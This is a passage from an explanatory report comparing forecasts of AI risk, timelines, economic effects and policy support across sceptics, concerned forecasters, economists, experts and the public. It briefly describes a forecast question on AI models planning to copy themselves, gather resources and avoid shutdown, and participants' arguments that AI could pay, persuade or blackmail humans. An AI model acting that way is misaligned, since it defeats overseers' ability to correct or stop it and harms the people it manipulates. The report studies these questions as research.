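with logarithms to base 10. Going from 20% to 50% scores 0.097, and going from 20% to 10% scores 0.016. The crux's value of information is the average of these scores, weighted by the chance of each result:

0.25 × 0.097 + 0.75 × 0.016 = 0.036

The highest possible score for this forecaster is 0.217, which they would get by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The event is therefore about 17% as informative as knowing the outcome.

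A frightening event can still score low if the forecaster thinks it unlikely. If the same person gave the event a 1% chance instead of 25%, and would still raise their forecast to 50% if it happened, the score would fall to about 0.5% of the maximum. Many of the sceptics' "red flags" scored low for this reason. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but the sceptics thought this so unlikely that the question had almost no value of information for them.

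A second score, the value of discrimination, measures whether two people would disagree less once they knew the answer to a question. The best-scoring question concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows two participants' answers, under the aliases the team gave them.

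| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15.0% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the team combined their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap after 2030 is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, 1.0 point less than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give a reduction of 1.22 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it shrinks by 5.35%, and then take 5.35% of 22.7.

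The 22.7 points are the gap between two participants, Blake and Yael, though they are sometimes mistaken for the average gap between the camps. Blake and Yael were the median pair when the team ranked all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant by how much of their disagreement this question would remove. The two groups' median estimates differed by 24.9 points at the start and 19.9 at the end. On either measure, the best question found in eight weeks would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

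If testers found the abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow, because Yael's estimate would rise by much more than Blake's. The gap is still expected to shrink on average, because testers are more likely to find nothing, which would lower Yael's estimate toward Blake's.

### Which cruxes were about timelines

Most questions about short-term AI progress scored close to zero, although they should have scored highly if disagreement about risk were mainly about how fast AI is advancing. The groups gave similar chances of AI being able to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 (70% for the median sceptic and 65% for the median concerned participant), and learning the answer would not have changed the median sceptic's view of the risk at all. The question of whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 had no value of information for the median person in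 either group.

The two groups had very different timelines on one question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which is a common way of defining transformative AI. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and the highest sceptic estimate (11.2%) was below the lowest concerned estimate (15%). If such growth occurred, the groups would still disagree about risk, with a median estimate of 26% in the concerned group and 0.5% among the sceptics. Ten participants said that such growth would make them more worried, eight that it would make them less worried, and four that it would make no difference. Some considered it a sign that humans could control very powerful AI, and others a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

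This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the timelines explanation, in which people agree about what advanced AI would do and disagree only about when it will arrive. It doesn't rule out a weaker version. The next-best question for bringing the camps together was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Many participants took such a fall as a sign of AI improving itself, and sudden progress of that kind would worry nearly everyone.

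Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds: the tournament's superforecasters for the sceptics, and five named AI alignment researchers for the concerned group. If at least three of the five researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than as something to imitate. Still, this suggests that people rely on different authorities, which could shape both their timelines and their risk estimates.

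These scores are rough. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disaster. With 11 people in each group, the ranking of many cruxes could also be due to chance.

### When AI becomes dangerous, and who responds

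The camps agreed more on longer-term questions. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that "powerful AI" would arrive by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Powerful AI was defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's median risk by these probabilities puts the risk, if powerful AI is developed this century, at roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost none of the gap in risk therefore comes from disagreement about whether powerful AI will exist by 2100. The question didn't cover when in the century it would arrive, so the two groups' dates could still be decades apart.

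The two groups were much further apart on a later milestone, the year when AI will have displaced humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". So sceptics expected powerful AI within about 75 years and AI dominance only after another 350. They expected this delay because some important tasks might remain out of reach long after AI could do most of the work, as with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots might improve more slowly than software, and that businesses and governments might be slow to adopt AI or decide not to use it. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

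Concerned participants thought the gap would be short because human-level AI would do AI research faster and more cheaply than people. They also argued that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could get humans to act for it by paying, persuading or blackmailing them.

The groups also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

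| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.)

The two groups see almost the same danger over a thousand years, but the concerned group expects it this century and the sceptics expect it later. This is the study's best evidence that the dispute about risk is partly about timing. Timing doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The concerned group's probability of a bad outcome of any kind before 2100 is about five times the sceptics', but its probability of an existential catastrophe in that period is over 160 times theirs. Much of the headline disagreement is therefore about extinction in particular, including whether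 an AI would have any reason to kill everyone and whether it could reach people in remote places.

The groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Sceptics thought that smaller accidents would come first and that people would react with regulation, better safeguards or a shutdown. One argued that humans have a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the other side assumed. Concerned participants answered that companies and governments have strong incentives to press ahead, and that countries would find it harder to cooperate on safety once AI brought large economic and strategic advantages. Still, three of them lowered their risk estimates during the project because of the political reaction to GPT-4, one from 60% to 30%. In these cases, expectations about policy shaped beliefs about risk, rather than the other way round, as is usually assumed.

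Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from how people reason about the future. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the many species that humans have driven to extinction, and was more willing to rely on theory. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this would be a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Otherwise, they might be making an exception for a cause they cared about. The study covered only AI, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

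### The expert panel

The institute launched a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025. Its group of experts is larger, at 339, and includes computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. They answer a new survey roughly every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

The April and May 2026 wave included the demanding definition of AGI described earlier. The median expert's date for it was 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047. The typical expert was very uncertain, giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century.

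The total variance in a set of forecasts is the uncertainty within each person's forecast plus the disagreement between people. If the typical expert's forecast follows a bell curve, a 26-year range for the middle half implies a standard deviation of about 19 years and a variance of about 370. The three-year difference between the experts' and superforecasters' medians adds only about 2, so knowing which group a forecast came from would remove less than 1% of the variance. This calculation ignores disagreement among the experts, which may be much larger. The next section discusses a formal split of this kind for economists' forecasts.

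The panel has measured a change in the expected size of AI's impact by 2040, not in the expected date of AGI. On the ten-level scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity, experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

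In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but they now give slightly earlier dates for some milestones. For example, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The groups that expected faster progress were also more optimistic. About 70% of superforecasters thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. If short timelines generally made people fearful, the order should have been the reverse. But the three groups differ in many other ways, so this pattern doesn't show whether people with shorter timelines are more fearful within each group.

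### The dispute over the panel's scenario question

One of the panel's most quoted results came from a question that its report misdescribed. The survey asked what percentage of the panel's members would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The report originally said instead that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario by 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained the error, building on a criticism by Yarrow Bouchard.

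The two questions can have very different answers. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their best answer to the survey question would be 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36%. On the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned this way. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and titotal suspected that many others had given their own probability of rapid progress.

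Bouchard also objected that even the slowest scenario has robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than this had no suitable option, and the scenario may have biased their answers towards faster progress.

The organisers corrected the wording wherever it appeared. They defended the format by saying that they can check a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been. They also argued that it is useful to separate an individual's view from the panel's, and that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but proposed also asking people for their own probabilities. That proposal matters a good deal for research on timelines and policy, because an answer to the current question mixes a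 respondent's belief about AI with a belief about their colleagues, and only the belief about AI could plausibly affect what policies they want.

### From danger to policy

The published results of these projects include participants' forecasts but not their policy preferences. The adversarial collaboration came closest to covering preferences, because several of its cruxes were policies. Participants forecast whether governments would adopt them and how the risk would change if they did.

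| Policy in force by 2030 | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Risk if adopted: concerned / sceptics | Risk if not: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| International pause on AI research of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 21.75% / 0.10% |
| US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |
| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 0.10% | 22.2% / 0.12% |

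Most participants appear to have estimated the risk they would expect if they learned that a policy had passed, rather than how much the policy itself would reduce the risk. If the figures did measure the policies' effects, a pause would remove more than half of the risk for the median concerned participant and about a tenth for the median sceptic, and compulsory testing would achieve nothing for either. But a government might require testing only after an alarming incident, so the effect of the law and the bad news behind it could cancel out. The team also didn't ask what the policies would cost, and someone could believe that a pause would halve the risk and still oppose it.

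People who estimate a low risk don't necessarily oppose strict rules, either. One sceptic told the team that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". The decision model described earlier supports this view for inexpensive policies. Among eight billion people, the sceptics' median risk of 0.12% amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths, and the concerned group's 20% to 1.6 billion. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would save about one million lives in expectation on the sceptics' figures and 160 million on the other group's. Either number could justify an inexpensive testing requirement. But a long halt to AI development might delay medical advances that would save millions of lives, so whether it was justified could depend on which estimate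 is used.

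## Do groups with similar forecasts want similar policies?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and members of the public for both their forecasts and their policy preferences. The two groups gave similar forecasts of American growth and employment, but 57.1% of the public backed a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of the economists. The answers are also relevant to the dispute over whether people who forecast different economic futures disagree about AI or about the economy.

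### Five groups and three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most of the results combine the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers by experience and continent. Only two of the economists came from the list of especially prominent economists, which included all the Nobel laureates.

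Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone used AI for that task.

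The survey's closest measure of a person's AI timeline is the probability they gave to the rapid scenario. More precisely, respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of a panel of experts looking back at the end of 2030. This question comes closer to measuring a person's own forecast than the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's disputed scenario question did.

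The table gives each group's average probability for the scenarios and its median forecasts for the economy. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was about 62% in early 2026.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
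| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Annual growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

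The groups differ most on growth in the 2040s after rapid AI progress, with AI experts expecting 5.3% a year and economists 3.5%. Both forecasts are far below the 30% a year that some writers on advanced AI have discussed. The economists said their forecasts were modest mainly because they expected slow adoption, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

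In the rapid scenario, economists expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They expected it to fall to 59.2% even in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference between the scenarios to AI. This is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million because the estimate is rough.

### How the variance decomposition works

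Two economists can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how capable AI will be, or about what a given level of capability would do to the economy. The team separated these two sources of disagreement with a variance decomposition, which calculates how much of the total spread in forecasts comes from each.

Imagine choosing an economist at random and then drawing a growth rate at random from the range that economist considers possible. After many draws, the growth rates will be spread out for four reasons:

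- Each economist is unsure what growth would be in a given scenario.
- Economists disagree with one another about growth in a given scenario.
- Each economist is unsure which scenario will occur.
- Economists disagree with one another about how likely the scenarios are.

If the dispute is mainly about how fast AI will progress, disagreement over how likely each scenario is should account for more of the spread than disagreement over growth within each scenario. The team had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so it merged the slow and moderate scenarios and calculated their combined range from the rapid and overall ranges.

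The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% (standard deviation 0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

The first step is to find the average growth rate in each scenario. A considers rapid progress four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast gets four times the weight in the rapid scenario:

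0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6

A similar calculation for the merged slow and moderate scenario gives 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24. The scenarios therefore differ by 5.36 points.

Disagreement about which scenario will occur contributes the square of that gap multiplied by the variance of the two probabilities. Each probability is 15 points away from their average of 25%, so this part is

5.36² × 0.15² = 0.65

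Disagreement about growth within a scenario depends on how far apart the two forecasters are once the scenario is fixed. They are 2 points apart in the rapid scenario and 0.4 points apart otherwise. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%, so this part is

0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19

The rest comes from the forecasters' own uncertainty, with 0.47 from uncertainty about growth within a scenario and 4.74 from uncertainty about which scenario will occur. The four parts add up to 6.05. The next table shows each part's share in this example and in two of the economists' real forecasts.

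| Source of the spread | Example | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the example, disagreement about AI progress matters more than three times as much as disagreement about its economic effects, so the method can produce that result. In the economists' growth forecasts, disagreement about economic effects is instead more than 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress. The pattern is the same for the other outcomes and groups. Among AI experts, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 62% of the spread in forecasts of participation in 2050, while disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for less than 1%.

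Most of the spread in growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from either kind of disagreement. The typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 1% or lower and a one-in-ten chance that it would be 4% or higher. Two economists whose best guesses differ by half a percentage point may therefore have very similar beliefs.

### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

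The results contradict the economist Tom Cunningham's conclusion, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), that the disagreement among published forecasts "is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters differ mainly about how capable AI will become, and agree fairly well about how quickly businesses adopt new technology and how far AI can substitute for human work.

The argument is plausible for published forecasts, which vary far more than the survey answers do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 30% for extra annual growth over the next decade. Some of that gap seems to come from different assumptions about AI. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the gains from uses of AI he thought realistic in the near term. At the high end, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models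 in which AI automates both production and research. As Karger and colleagues acknowledge, these economists partly agree on the mechanisms and are describing very different AI systems.

The 0.3% figure depends on the gap in expected growth between scenarios as well as on how much people's probabilities differ. The published results imply a gap of only about one percentage point for 2025–29, and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the economists' probabilities of rapid progress. Squaring and multiplying these gives 1² × 0.08² = 0.0064, which is about 0.3% of the total variance of 2.23.

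So the figure is small largely because economists expect similar growth in every scenario. If they expected rapid progress to add about 7 points of growth, and everything else stayed the same, disagreement about AI progress would matter as much as disagreement about its effects. Cunningham could therefore be right about a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth. The survey result is still meaningful, because people who disagree about whether machines better than humans at most tasks would add one point to growth or twenty have a real disagreement about economics.

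The timing of the questions also reduces the gap. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029, before the most capable systems in the rapid scenario need to exist. The 2045–49 forecasts don't have this problem, and their implied gap is larger, at about 1.4 points. Even so, disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for only 0.3% of the spread.

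Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, and merging treats the effect of those differences as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is probably modest, because economists' median growth forecasts were similar, at 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one. If their probabilities for the slow scenario had a standard deviation of about 30 points, the hidden part would be (0.6 × 0.3)² ÷ 2.23, or about 1.5% of the total variance. Counting it as disagreement about AI would still leave disagreement about economic effects about eight times as large.

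The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious weakness, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030. Two economists who assume the same rapid progress up to that year may expect very different AI systems in 2050. Some of the 39.7% that the decomposition attributes to disagreement about economic effects on participation may therefore be disagreement about what AI will be able to do after 2030.

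The team notes that each scenario combines mental tasks with robotics, so two people who chose the same scenario could have had different machines in mind. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent might picture AI that barely qualifies while another pictures something far more capable. The team thinks these differences had a limited effect because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly expected faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. It also suggests that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the forecasting page displayed prominently, and that the sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations about AI.

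A simpler comparison, without the decomposition, supports the team's conclusion. The median probability that economists gave the rapid scenario was 10%. Those who gave it a higher probability forecast 2.6% growth for 2025–29, compared with 2.2% for the rest. The difference is small, and the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. When asked to assume rapid progress, the economists who thought it more likely forecast slightly lower growth (3.3%) than the others (3.5%).

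Respondents' views about AI's economic effects predicted how many jobs they expected to disappear much better than their timelines did, which predicted little. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario thought labor force participation would then fall to 46.6% by 2050, while other economists expected 58%. Among superforecasters, the figures were 30% and 59%. The high-growth groups included only 15 economists and 10 superforecasters, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but gaps of 11 and 29 points are large.

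A change in timelines also provides some evidence. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the full survey. The median growth forecast for 2025–29 was still 2.5%. The two samples contained different economists, so the comparison is rough.

### Support for six policies

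Respondents then estimated how each of six policies would affect growth and participation, and said whether the United States should adopt it with at most minor changes.

| Policy | What it would do | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Up to $25,000 a year for two years for people who lose jobs in industries at high risk of automation | Payroll tax of 0.5% |
| Unemployment insurance | 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months for the same workers | Higher payroll taxes on employers |
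| Universal basic income | $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | Value-added tax of 15% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI | Public spending of 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI | Value-added tax of 0.7% |
| Compute tax | $50 per megawatt-hour on very large AI electricity users, paid out to consumers | AI companies and other large users |
| Job guarantee | A job with benefits at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one | Value-added tax of 0.5% |

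The economists' forecasts of the policies' effects poorly predicted which ones they supported. The next table gives their median estimates of the effects in 2030, in percentage points, and the share of each group in favour.

| Policy | Effect on growth | Effect on participation | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
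| Unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income | 0 | −2.0 | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| "Manhattan Project" | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Compute tax | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 0 | +1.0 | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, and they supported it least. They expected unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, but 62.3% supported it, partly because some valued it as protection against social instability. Objections to the job guarantee were mostly about the quality of the jobs. One economist called it "expensive make-work", and others expected it to draw people away from more productive employers. Useless jobs raise participation as much as useful ones, so an economist could forecast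 a large rise and still think the policy harmful.

The public expected the guarantee to raise participation by 2 points, more than economists expected but too little to explain a 43-point gap in support. AI experts expected more growth from the "Manhattan Project" than any other group (half a point a year), yet they were split almost evenly among supporting it, opposing it and being unsure. In terms of the decision model described earlier, the groups disagree less about what a policy would do than about how much its effects are worth and what it would cost.

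Differences in timelines can't explain the gaps either. The public gave rapid progress a slightly higher chance than economists did, 18.1% against 14.0%. For that 4.1-point difference to account for the whole gap in support for a job guarantee, each extra point of probability would have to raise support by more than 10 percentage points. The middle half of economists gave probabilities from 6.7% to 20%, so support would have to differ by about 140 points across that range, which is impossible. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a lower chance than economists did but were twice as likely to support the guarantee.

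Groups with similar forecasts also disagreed about acceleration. Superforecasters and economists gave similar chances of rapid progress and identical growth forecasts, but 55.8% of economists supported the "Manhattan Project", compared with 21.1% of superforecasters. Half of the superforecasters opposed it. Superforecasters expected it to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and economists expected 0.3, which may explain some of the difference in support.

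The groups were within ten points of each other on retraining and unemployment insurance. Both measures are fairly familiar, and few people objected to the small payroll tax for retraining, which fits the decision model's prediction for inexpensive policies. Universal basic income is harder to reconcile with the model, because it would cost far more than the other five policies, yet support for it varied by only 13 points. The groups were apparently lukewarm about it for different reasons.

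### The comparison nobody has published

These comparisons between groups can hide a link between individuals. Members of the public who think rapid progress is likely might support a job guarantee much more often than those who don't, even if the public and economists have nearly the same average timeline. Karger and colleagues collected the data to test this but did not publish the result. They compared the growth and participation forecasts of respondents who gave high and low chances of rapid progress, but reported support for the policies only by group.

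The sample of 401 members of the public is large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.1, while the sample of 69 economists could detect only correlations of about 0.24 or more. Correlations near zero in both groups would be much stronger evidence that timelines don't influence policy preferences than the comparison of group averages is.

Expected AI progress may affect policy views, at least in principle. Economists thought a job guarantee would raise participation by 2 points in the rapid scenario, twice its effect in their overall forecast. Some argued that guaranteed jobs could sustain spending and social stability if demand for human workers collapsed. Others thought retraining might be hopeless in the same scenario because machines would learn new jobs faster than people. A shorter timeline could therefore make a job guarantee more attractive and retraining less so, and a scale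 that averaged support for the two would miss both effects.

The question about support can't show this, because respondents gave one answer per policy, not one per scenario. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance might oppose a job guarantee now but want one if rapid progress arrived. Asking about support in each scenario would show how many people hold such conditional views. It would also separate people who reject a policy in any circumstances from those waiting for evidence, whose support depends on the timeline.

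Causation may also run from policy to timelines. One economist wrote that the "Manhattan Project" would make the rapid scenario more likely. Someone who expects the government to adopt such a programme therefore has a reason to expect faster progress, whether or not they support it. The median economist gave the United States a 15% chance of adopting it by the end of 2026, the highest for any of the six policies.

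These results apply mainly to policies that would help workers or accelerate AI. None of the six policies would require safety tests, restrict what AI companies may build or halt development. The compute tax comes closest because it would raise the cost of running large AI systems, and a few economists thought it would slow automation. But a respondent might support it for the cheques it would send to consumers.

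### Different expectations, the same worry about regulation

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found the opposite combination in two groups that had very different expectations but a similar view of government. In summer and autumn 2024 it surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts, and asked both groups many of the same questions. The table shows some of the answers reported by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

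| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit them than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

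Despite these differences in outlook, both groups worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Among the public, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans held this view. About 21% of the experts and 16% of the public were unsure. If optimism about AI led people to oppose regulation, the experts should have worried much more than the public about the government going too far.

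Pew asked what effects people expected from AI, not when they expected it to reach any level of capability, so this comparison can't test timelines directly. The closest questions were about whether AI would do certain jobs better than the people who now do them. Experts were more confident in AI on many of these jobs. For example, 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought AI would drive better. Few people in either group thought it would write better songs. These questions concern current AI, and someone who thinks it drives well could still expect AGI to be decades away.

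The agreement on regulation probably comes largely from problems that people already see. About 70% of the experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group had the same level of concern about bias. A person can want rules against biased hiring software without having a forecast for AGI. In the decision model, the probability that such harm occurs during the life of a law is close to one for everybody, so differences in timelines have almost no effect.

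Shared distrust may also contribute. Experts at universities were more likely than those at companies to lack confidence in how companies develop and use AI (60% vs. 39%), but the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate it. People can also worry that the government will do too little while doubting that it would regulate well. Among Republicans, 70% had little or no confidence in the government, compared with 54% of Democrats, which may be one reason fewer Republicans wanted it to go further. The survey dates also matter, because people answered before the change of administration in January 2025, and whether someone answers "not far enough" depends on what they expect the government in power to do.

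Pew's question was also much less specific than those about the six economic policies. It didn't mention any rule, cost or tax, so a person could agree that regulation would be too weak while thinking of almost any law. In a September 2025 interview about the surveys with Pew's Eileen Yam, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said he partly shared the public's fears that AI will weaken human abilities and relationships. But he wouldn't have put them at the top of his own list, and he doubted that many people in the AI industry would. An expert who wants tests for dangerous models and a parent who wants chatbots out of classrooms would both tell Pew that regulation will be too weak, but they might oppose each other's proposals.

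## Do members of the public who expect advanced AI soon want it slowed?

Surveys have asked members of the public when they expect advanced AI and whether they want AI slowed or banned. In 2023 the typical American who gave a date expected AGI in two years, and 63% wanted to ban AGI smarter than humans. The published results don't show that people want a ban because they think AGI is close, and the indirect evidence about who wants AI slowed is mixed.

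### What the public expects

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves, the last of which asked 1,099 American adults about both dates and policy between May and July 2023. Excluding those who answered "never", the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. In the same wave, 64% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans, and 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down.

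The Sentience Institute did not define AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, so that it could record what the words meant to ordinary people. Respondents seem to have understood them differently from experts, who often treat AGI and human-level AI as much the same thing. Respondents put AGI and human-level AI three years apart, and expected superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI. ChatGPT had come out about six months before the survey, and some people may have thought that a chatbot able to talk about anything was nearly "general" already.

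Leaving out the "never" answers also makes the median earlier. If 10% of respondents had said never, as they did about sentient AI in another 2023 wave, the median of the whole sample would be the 56th percentile of the remaining answers, so the change would probably be small. The effect is much larger in a Swedish survey. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports answers from 1,026 of 4,046 randomly sampled Swedish adults invited to take part between June and October 2024. Respondents first said whether AI would ever lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and only those who said yes were asked for a date. About 72% said it would never happen, and 13% expected it within ten years. The Swedish median is 11 to 15 years if the "never" answers are dropped, as in AIMS, and "never" if they are kept.

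Some of the gap between the countries is probably due to how the questions were asked. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that they asked about jobs, for which the machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave much later dates than they did for tasks. Opening with a yes-or-no question also makes it easy for respondents to say no.

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report, the median forecast was slightly better than even odds of advanced AI within ten years, so short public timelines predate ChatGPT. Americans were then divided on developing it. In a 2023 survey, the typical expected date was earlier and most people supported a ban. The two surveys can't show a trend, though, because respondents gave a probability in the first and a number of years in the second, and supporting development is not the opposite of supporting a ban.

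### Why two averages can't answer the question

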